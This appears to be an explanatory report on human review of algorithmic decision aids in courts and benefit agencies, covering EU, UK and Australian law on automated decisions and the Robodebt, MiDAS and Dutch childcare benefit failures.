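# Human oversight of AI in legal and administrative decisions, and whether tested behaviour carries over to use

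## Decision aids in courts and agencies, and the two questions about them

A decision aid is software whose output informs an official decision about a person. A judge deciding on bail may see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court. A benefits caseworker may see a program's calculation of a claimant's entitlement, and an asylum caseworker may see a machine-written summary of the applicant's interview. The judge or caseworker is the reviewer, the official who sees the output and may accept, change or reject it. A decision process has a human in the loop if a reviewer must act on each case before the decision takes effect.

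Public bodies adopt these tools largely because they have many decisions to make. They want to make them quickly and with less subjective bias, as Ferrari Zumbini explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026). Italy's Law 132/2025 requires public authorities to use AI to shorten procedures and raise the quality and quantity of services.

Nobody has a full count of the tools in use. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a voluntary inventory of court technology. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 tools, most of them European. CEPEJ added 51 of these in 2025 and classed 33 of the 51 as decision support, a broad category that runs from summarising texts to calculating scales for sentences and compensation. A register of algorithmic tools in British administration,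 described in Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, held 55 tools as of 2025. CEPEJ notes reports that AI makes legal work faster, but it finds no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. It adds that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on the effects.

### Four kinds of decision aid

A rule engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as an income ceiling or a residence requirement, to the facts entered for a case and returns the result. The same facts always produce the same answer, so a mistake in a rule recurs in every case that rule applies to. Rule engines are the oldest of the four kinds. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, which examined 200 government uses, describes long-standing use of rule-based systems alongside selective use of machine learning and limited use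 of generative AI.

A risk score adds up points for a short list of recorded facts, weighted by how strongly each is thought to be associated with the outcome, and gives the total as a number or a category. Two American examples recur in the literature, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS. The PSA, which courts use before trial, has nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them easily. COMPAS is a commercial product, and its owner publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found a roughly similar additive formula. Probation services, including the Dutch one, have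 also used such scores.

A machine-learned classifier is a formula that assigns each new case to a class. A computer selects the formula by trying many candidates on past cases and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. Such classifiers are rarer in criminal risk assessment than the public debate suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in real use, a classifier at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole that combined the results of many decision trees. Courts may lose little by keeping the older scores, since the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed, possibly because the inputs (age, criminal record, pending charges, employment) are too few to contain many complicated patterns. Machine learning has more to offer with text, audio and video.

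A language model can summarise a file or draft a ruling. It produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given the instruction, the source document and the text so far. CEPEJ, writing about machine translation, points out that such tools predict words from probability rather than from meaning or truth. A summary that leaves out a decisive fact can therefore read as smoothly as one that includes it, so a reviewer may miss the omission.

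### Where a decision aid enters a decision

The earliest point at which AI can affect a decision is the selection of cases. Brazil's tax courts use AI to group similar appeals and assign them to the same officers, according to the OECD. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports that courts in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, France, Greece, Slovenia and Spain use AI for tasks such as routing cases, summarising rulings and managing records. Selection can determine whose file gets a closer look and how soon, even though it looks clerical. It also limits what review can achieve, because if a fraud model wrongly passes over a claim, no investigator opens the file and notices the mistake.

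The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts* reports that Singapore's courts have tools that summarise pleadings and compare the parties' arguments, and that they class summarisation as low risk and AI-assisted drafting as medium risk. A British legal opinion on two asylum tools, reported by the immigration law service EIN, gives a reason to doubt the low ranking, which is that the tools create new text for the decision-maker as well as indexing what is already there. Whether the low ranking is right probably depends on whether the reviewer still reads the whole file. If she does, a bad summary wastes some of her time, but if she reads only the summary, she decides the case without whatever it omits.

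A decision aid may also recommend an outcome or supply a prediction that points towards one. Pretrial scores work this way, as does BÄR, which Sweden's Public Employment Service uses to predict a jobseeker's chances of finding work and to guide the support it offers. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output.

In principle, a court or agency drafts its reasons after reaching a decision, but a draft usually already contains a conclusion. In 2024 the public prosecution service of Buenos Aires began exploring ChatGPT for analysing cases and drafting decisions, and the OECD reports that drafting time fell from an hour to ten minutes. A Bulgarian tool in the CEPEJ inventory generates draft judicial acts from binding case law and rulings that senior judges have selected.

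Finally, the software may make the decision itself. CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated court decisions without human supervision. Administrative agencies have more scope for full automation, because a rule engine that calculates an entitlement can also issue the result. Data protection law treats decisions made without meaningful human involvement as a separate category, so a decision's legal treatment can depend on whether a reviewer really considered the case.

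### What the state owes the person

When the state decides against someone, most legal systems give that person notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal, though the details vary with the country and the kind of decision. Notice means the authority tells the person about the decision, and often about the case against them beforehand. Reasons explain which facts and rules the decision rests on. A hearing lets the person respond, orally or in writing, to someone who can still be persuaded. An appeal takes the decision to another body that has the power to correct it.

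The basic legal requirements for public decisions stay the same whatever technology an authority uses, as Galetta and Hofmann argue with regard to Europe in *Evolving AI-based automation* (2023). In China, which has a different legal tradition, courts have authority to scrutinise an algorithm's operation for fairness, transparency and due process, whether it follows fixed rules or learned from data, according to *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026).

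Legal protections are easier to keep in law than to deliver in practice. *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals* (Conticelli, 2026) treats it as widely accepted in scholarship and the leading case law that AI involvement weakens the safeguards of the people directly affected. A person who does not know that a score existed cannot contest it at the hearing. A caseworker who followed a score without understanding it can only repeat the number as a reason, which leaves an appeal body little to examine.

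### Errors, AUC and calibration in a group of 100 people

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants before trial, so that everyone's outcome becomes known. Twenty miss their court date and 80 attend. A risk score had placed them in three bands (the figures are invented):

| Band | Stated risk of missing court | People | Missed court | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Medium | 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
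| High | 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |

If the court treats only the high band as a warning, it flags 20 people. Eleven of them attended court anyway and are false positives. Of the 80 people it did not flag, 11 missed court and are false negatives. Extending the warning to the medium band cuts the false negatives from 11 to 5 but raises the false positives from 11 to 35. Statistics cannot settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who fails to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the threshold a normative matter.

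Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor way to judge the score. When the warning is set on the high band, the score is correct for 78 people, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 80.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Pairing each of the 20 people here who missed court with each of the 80 who attended gives 1,600 pairs. The person who missed court has the higher band in 891 pairs, and the two share a band in 468. The AUC is therefore (891 + 468/2) / 1,600, or about 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This value is realistic, since a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found AUCs of 0.64 to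 0.73 for six pretrial instruments.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. The invented score is perfectly calibrated; for example, six of the 30 people it put at 20% missed court. AUC cannot detect poor calibration, because it depends only on the order in which the score ranks people. If the score had stated risks of 20%, 40% and 90% for the same three bands, every defendant's risk would have appeared twice as high as it was, but the AUC would still be 0.70. A judge who reads "90%" on a form is relying on calibration, but very few validation studies, which check a tool's predictions against known outcomes, report it.

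### The two questions

Authorities usually offer two assurances about a decision aid: a person reviews its output, and somebody tested it before deployment. Each depends on a factual claim that may be false. Do reviewers catch the aid's errors? And do the developer's or agency's test results predict what happens in operational use, on real cases with consequences for people? The extent to which they do is called transfer.

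Good test results do not answer the question about review. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well a tool predicts from what happens once a judge has its advice, and they note that even a highly accurate recommendation may change little if judges routinely disregard it. Reviewers may also accept bad output from a tool with a high AUC.

A British pilot left both questions open. In 2024 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The trial had two eight-week phases and a comparison group that worked without the tool. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, and a sample check found decisions of similar quality in both groups.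 But technical specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not measure whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries. It is also uncertain whether the results would carry over to wider use, because the ministry chose the two participating units for their availability, and it cautions that small pilots give only an indication of a full rollout.

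The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. When a member of parliament asked how the ministry would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, the minister replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). He also mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and said that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were being set out. He did not mention specialists screening each summary. If they no longer do so, and the error rate is the same as in the pilot, about one summary in eleven reaches a caseworker with something wrong or missing.

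*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that a system will perform reliably and that human operators will inevitably catch whatever goes wrong. These assumptions are tempting together because trusting the reviewers seems to excuse thin testing, and trusting the tests seems to excuse light review.

Human reviewers depend on the tests of a decision aid. Someone who redid every case from the beginning would catch many errors but save no time, so reviewers have to choose where to look closely, which requires knowing where the aid is unreliable. The EDPS recommends that systems display confidence scores for this purpose, but those scores are only as reliable as the testing behind them. A judge who knows that 9 of the 20 high-band defendants in the example missed court will take a high score as a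 reason to read the file closely. Suppose that in her own court the true figure is 4 in 20. The form still shows 45%, more than double the real risk, and she may never discover the error from her own cases, because a defendant she detains has no opportunity to miss court. She could learn the right figure only from a test whose results hold for the people who come before her.

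## What the law counts as a human decision

When a public body promises that a person reviews a decision aid's output, the promise can refer to any of three legal notions. A solely automated decision is one that an authority takes about a particular person without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful human involvement means that someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome considers the case. A system has effective oversight when people can understand, monitor and stop it, even if nobody looks at most of the cases it handles. An authority can therefore comply with a rule about oversight and still take solely automated decisions. Public law adds an older requirement that an official must personally make any judgment a statute assigns to her.

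### Solely automated decisions

The main European rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ending someone's benefit has a legal effect. An automatic refusal of online credit is the standard example of a similarly significant effect.

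Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies rely mainly on legislation, because their decisions seldom involve a contract and a claimant can hardly refuse consent to the agency that pays her. A separate EU directive imposes a similar ban on police, prosecutors and criminal courts.

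The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) made it harder for an organisation to stay outside Article 22 by leaving the last step to an employee. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but it withheld how it weighted the data as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

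The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the woman would be unable to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, having formally decided nothing, would not owe her one. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds organisations whether or not anyone invokes it.

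The Court did not say how often decisions must follow a score before they count as relying on it strongly. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so near-automatic reliance is enough. The position of an official who follows a score in 70% of cases is unclear, since she may agree with it for reasons of her own. The case concerned two companies and a loan. The same reasoning would apply to a fraud score that one department sends to another, because the person affected faces the same gap in legal protection, although the Court did not have to decide that.

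A person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025, after a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. She was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

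In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of circumstances that permit solely automated decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, which the Commission proposed separately from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

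### Meaningful human involvement

The GDPR does not define how much human involvement a decision needs to fall outside Article 22. The EU's data protection regulators have issued guidelines under which a "token gesture" is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

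The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR contain the general rules, and sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* contain parallel rules for law enforcement bodies such as the police. Both sets have applied in full since 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour.

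Parliament left "meaningful" undefined beyond that, but it gave ministers power to make regulations declaring that a described type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses must approve the regulations, which could rule out a cursory check or accept one as sufficient.

The consequences have also changed, from prohibition to safeguards, according to the *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. An authority may now take a significant decision by computer alone if it informs the person, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. A law enforcement body may omit all four safeguards for certain reasons, including to avoid prejudicing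 an investigation, so the person may never learn that a computer decided first. The body must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

An authority that can show meaningful human involvement owes the person none of these four safeguards, although any ordinary right of appeal remains. This gives organisations a reason to describe their tools as support for a human decision. Only 1% of British businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, and the ICO notes that many organisations prefer labels such as "decision support". The ICO also cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and checks that an organisation calls significant might still fail the legal test.

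The British register of algorithmic tools, which had more than 100 entries by November 2025, uses a different threshold. It covers tools that significantly influence public decisions, so a department may have to register a tool as influential while maintaining that its officials make the decisions.

The ICO's guidance is meant to show organisations what counts as a human decision. The ICO opened a consultation on a draft in March 2026, with a final version to follow.

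### Effective oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems, and it divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or markets it, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems. Four groups of these matter here:

- **Benefits:** systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
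- **Law enforcement:** systems that estimate the risk of offending or reoffending, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during an investigation. The Act bans outright any prediction of crime that rests only on profiling or personality traits.
- **Migration:** systems that assess the risk a person poses, or help to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.
- **Justice:** systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts.

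A system in these groups is not classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The maker of a tool that summarises interviews might call it preparatory, but that would be hard to defend where caseworkers rely on the summary to decide whom to believe. The Act does not cover most rule engines, because its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people. An agency could therefore use such an engine to stop thousands of payments without any obligation under Article 14.

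Article 14 starts with design. The provider must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must then be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

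- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may lift that requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

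These are abilities, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how much reviewers must use them. It does not require a person to look at each case or reviewers to catch a set share of errors. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias may also still fail to resist it. Article 26 goes a little further by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

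The Act gives people a broader right to an explanation than the GDPR does. Under Article 86, a person can ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects her, even if an official made the decision based on the system's output. She does not have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for these four groups were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design before then. A benefits classifier that an agency introduces in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it.

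### The rule against delegating a judgment

Since long before computers, courts in common-law countries have required an official with a statutory discretion to exercise it personally, or through someone the law permits to act for her. She may take advice and follow a policy, but she may not simply obey someone else or refuse to consider an exceptional case. The legislature gave the decision to that official, and she is accountable for the result.

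In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court held by two to one that a computer-generated letter from the tax office did not contain a decision. The letter invited Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, to pay a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. It explained that an official had entered details into a template for bulk letters and had never decided to waive the rest. The majority accepted this explanation. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and that no conclusion had been reached in this case. Justice Kerr dissented, noting that automated systems were already challenging the expectation that a human mental process comes before every decision.

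The requirement of human thought worked against Mr Pintarich, because it allowed the tax office to avoid being bound by its own letter. It also cast doubt on automated decisions that no statute explicitly authorises. Australia's parliament has often given that authority. By 2024 its legislation contained 46 provisions allowing a computer to make decisions, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney.

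Judges have no comparable permission. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines forbid judges from delegating decision-making authority to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, however capable. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *Loomis* that judges may consider a risk score as long as it does not determine the sentence.

The judiciary of England and Wales set a similar limit in a position statement of October 2026. It says AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" (quoted by Legal Cheek, a legal news site) or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. A steering group under the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, controls which tools the courts develop, test and deploy. *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), from the law firm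 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes pilots ranging from transcription to summarising documents.

A judge can check an AI-generated citation in minutes, and should, because some judgments have contained invented authorities. Checking a summary takes far longer, because she can do it only by reading the file. Under October 2025 guidance for judges, which EIN reproduces, AI may support a judge's direct engagement with the evidence but may not replace it.

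Some senior judges worry more about courts relying on AI habitually than about any single delegated decision. Dame Victoria Sharp warned of a "gradual drift" from standardised summaries and risk scores to standardised outcomes, as The Justice Gap reported in *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. She said a court could remain formally independent while depending on technology that it cannot inspect or challenge. Rules against delegation do not easily prevent this drift, because a judge still signs each order.

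### Australia lets a computer form a state of mind

Australia, by contrast, changed its law in 2026 to let computer programs make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for services to disabled people. The scheme's agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. Parliament passed the amending bill on 19 August. It received Royal Assent the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation provisions took effect a week later, on the timetable in People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*.

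An evaluative determination means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes how a program is to make one. The agency's chief executive first issues a written procedure listing circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect. A case that fits none of them goes to a person. A program might, for example, approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the claimant's existing plan.

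According to the department, the computer exercises no real discretion. The chief executive has already exercised it for a whole class of cases, and the law treats the program's action as the chief executive's. This resolves the problem in *Pintarich*, because nobody has to show a mental process in the individual case.

It does not protect people whose cases are exceptional. Suppose the procedure rejects every claim above a certain amount, and a claimant has an unusual reason for exceeding it. Her case fits a listed circumstance, so the program rejects it and no official sees her reason. A human official applying the same policy would have had to consider whether to depart from it. Much of the risk therefore depends on how narrowly the chief executive defines the listed circumstances. The agency must publish each procedure seven days before making it, which gives critics a chance to spot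 a bad one.

Under the Act, the chief executive oversees the whole arrangement. Spending one second on each of a day's claims would take more than 183 hours, so this can only mean overseeing the system, not each decision. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps, such as testing and audits, to ensure that the program does only what a person could validly do. Failure to take those steps does not invalidate the program's decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing defends this rule by arguing that doubt about thousands of daily decisions would disrupt payments, and it adds that judicial review remains available.

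The chief executive alone may also replace an automated decision that is not "correct or preferable", and may backdate the replacement to the day of the original. Brennan and colleagues know of no precedent in Australian law for automating discretion. They object that front-line staff will see mistakes they cannot correct, that requests will pile up in one office, and that the chief executive has no duty to consider them. The first objection seems to me the strongest of their criticisms, because front-line staff are the people most likely to notice an error.

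They also feared that claimants would lose internal review, because the NDIS Act bars officials from reviewing their own decisions and the computer's decisions count as the chief executive's. The memorandum largely addresses this concern, because a specific provision lets the chief executive personally review the computer's decisions and existing rights of review remain. The Attorney-General is also developing a broader framework for automated decisions across the federal government, iTnews reported in July 2026.

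### Three officials

If a caseworker approves every score she receives, her record is suspicious but not conclusive, because the cases may have been easy and the scores right. Better evidence would be whether she opened the files, how long she spent on them and whether she could explain a particular case. If she only clicked "approve", the decisions were solely automated under both EU and British law, and after *SCHUFA* the organisation that produced the scores may be answerable too. The system could still comply with Article 14, since it let her override the scores even though she never did. Under the rule against delegation, she failed to exercise her judgment, but a claimant would struggle to prove that because a signed form doesn't show whether she thought about the case.

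In their submission, Brennan and colleagues describe a plan for the NDIS in which assessors would interview people with the help of a tool called I-CAN. Assessors could ask for a fresh assessment with different inputs but could not amend the support plan the tool generated. A spokesperson for the agency denied that this was an automated system, because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person makes a process less automated only if she has real power over the outcome.

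The European regulators' guidelines support that reply, because their test includes authority to change the decision. The agency has an argument, since an assessor who decides whether someone "needs help" with washing is making a judgment that may determine the result. But if she thinks the result is wrong, she can change it only by entering different answers, which may mean recording something she does not believe. A high-risk system would also fail Article 14 if its users had no way to disregard its output. The same objection was made to Australia's aged-care assessment tool. In public law, the arrangement is safe only where a statute authorises the computer to decide or where applying the rule requires no judgment.

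The hardest case is a judge who edits a draft written by AI. If she has already reached her conclusion and uses the AI to write it up, she remains the decision-maker on any of these tests. Birss did something close to this in 2023, when he put text from ChatGPT into a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise whether ChatGPT's was acceptable.

The legal position changes if the judge receives a draft containing a result before deciding. *SCHUFA* concerned a probability score, and it is uncertain whether a court would say that a judge "draws strongly" on a draft in the same sense. *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), the Supreme Court of Singapore's summary of a speech, reports Menon's view that the case for AI is strongest in acquiring information, weaker in analysing it or proposing outcomes, and weakest in formulating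 a judge's reasons. He also warned of "hidden institutional delegation".

The number of edits a judge makes to a draft is a poor guide to whether the judge has delegated the decision. A judge may polish every sentence without questioning the conclusion, or may read the entire file, agree with the draft and change nothing. Someone appealing against the judgment sees only the final text, which may be identical in both cases.

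## Failures in public administration

The best-documented failures of decision aids come from benefit systems. Courts, auditors or official inquiries have examined all five cases below, two from Australia and one each from Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa. Only the Dutch authority used a machine-learned classifier. The other four schemes used fixed rules, and the EU's AI Act mostly does not cover such systems.

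### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If they didn't supply them, the department divided their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and used that average to recalculate their benefit for each one.

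This method, called income averaging, fails because the benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a benefit lets people earn $100 a fortnight without penalty and then falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. A woman earns $13,000 over 10 fortnights of work, loses her job, and spends the other 16 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She declares this correctly and receives the full benefit. Averaging assigns her $13,000 / 26 = $500 in every fortnight, including the 16 in which she earned nothing. The program therefore recalculates her benefit as ($500 − $100) × 50% = $200 lower in each of those 16 fortnights and bills her for 16 × $200 = $3,200, although she owes nothing.

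The average would have been right if she had earned a steady $500 all year. But people who claim unemployment benefit have usually just lost work or are about to find it, so their incomes are almost always uneven. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report to the later royal commission, gives figures for Newstart and Youth Allowance, the two benefits that accounted for 75% of the people affected. Only 20% to 40% of recipients had any earnings while on these benefits. Any pay the tax office had recorded for the others must have come from another part of the year.

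The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Officials had normally investigated a mismatch before raising a debt, but Robodebt moved that work to the recipient. Staff still handled cases in the early pilot, but they also averaged annual income by dividing it by 26, so they got the same results as a computer would have.

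Some reviewers caught the error, but the scheme continued. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous first-tier cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and the department did not appeal them to a level where the ruling might have been published, so each decision helped only the person who brought the case. The royal commission also heard evidence that officials ignored advice questioning the scheme's legality. The scheme ended after the Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful in November 2019, in a case the government had stopped contesting.

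Counts of the people affected differ, partly because some cover people who had debts raised against them and others cover people who paid. The department raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that it collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

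### MiDAS and the 93% error rate

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusation was more serious. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, issued findings of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that when it received conflicting information about a claim, for instance from a claimant and her former employer, MiDAS could stop payment, establish an overpayment with fraud penalties, and send the claimant a questionnaire. A mismatch between two records is poor evidence of fraud, which depends on what a person knew and intended. According to Bridge Michigan, the state had designed the system to run without human oversight.

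The 93% error rate often quoted for all of MiDAS's fraud findings comes from a state review of only part of the caseload. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state found the system was wrong in 93% of those it re-examined. The state re-examined 22,427 findings that the software had made with no staff involvement, and the agency withdrew 20,965 of them.

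An earlier figure of 92% is based on appeals. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not, so the 92% figure may overstate the problem. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, and many could not appeal in time.

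A later review produced a much lower figure, 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of a group of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week she claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

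The agency reversed these averaging cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record of wages, which the agency often struggled to get. A reversal therefore does not prove that the claimant was honest, and the reversal rates are best read as the share of accusations that the agency could not support. The rates are still damning, because the agency had already imposed the penalties.

Human involvement seems to have helped, but it still offered little protection against false accusations. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the agency's completed reviews had found 85% of the software's own fraud findings wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of their involvement. The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now leaves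 them to trained staff.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classifier, trained on past applications, to score new ones, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The classifier's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

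According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who opened a file knew that the classifier had picked it but not why. Without knowing what the suspicion was, they could not test it against the evidence. They could still look for something wrong, and childcare claims involve enough contracts and payment records that small defects are easy to find.

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit, so a shortfall of a few hundred euros could lead to a demand for many thousands. The administration argued that the statute required this. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019, when it changed its interpretation and allowed a proportionate reduction.

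The classifier was only one route into this process. A separate fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped benefits for all the parents who used them, without using the classifier's scores. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families in 2017, and persistent work by a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament uncovered the rest. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Early official estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 30,000. It is unclear how many of them the classifier selected, so it would be wrong to blame it for the whole scandal.

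### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In May 2020 South Africa's social security agency introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for people with little or no income. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month, and the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in its target group, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the result of an automated check final. The check searched applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income.

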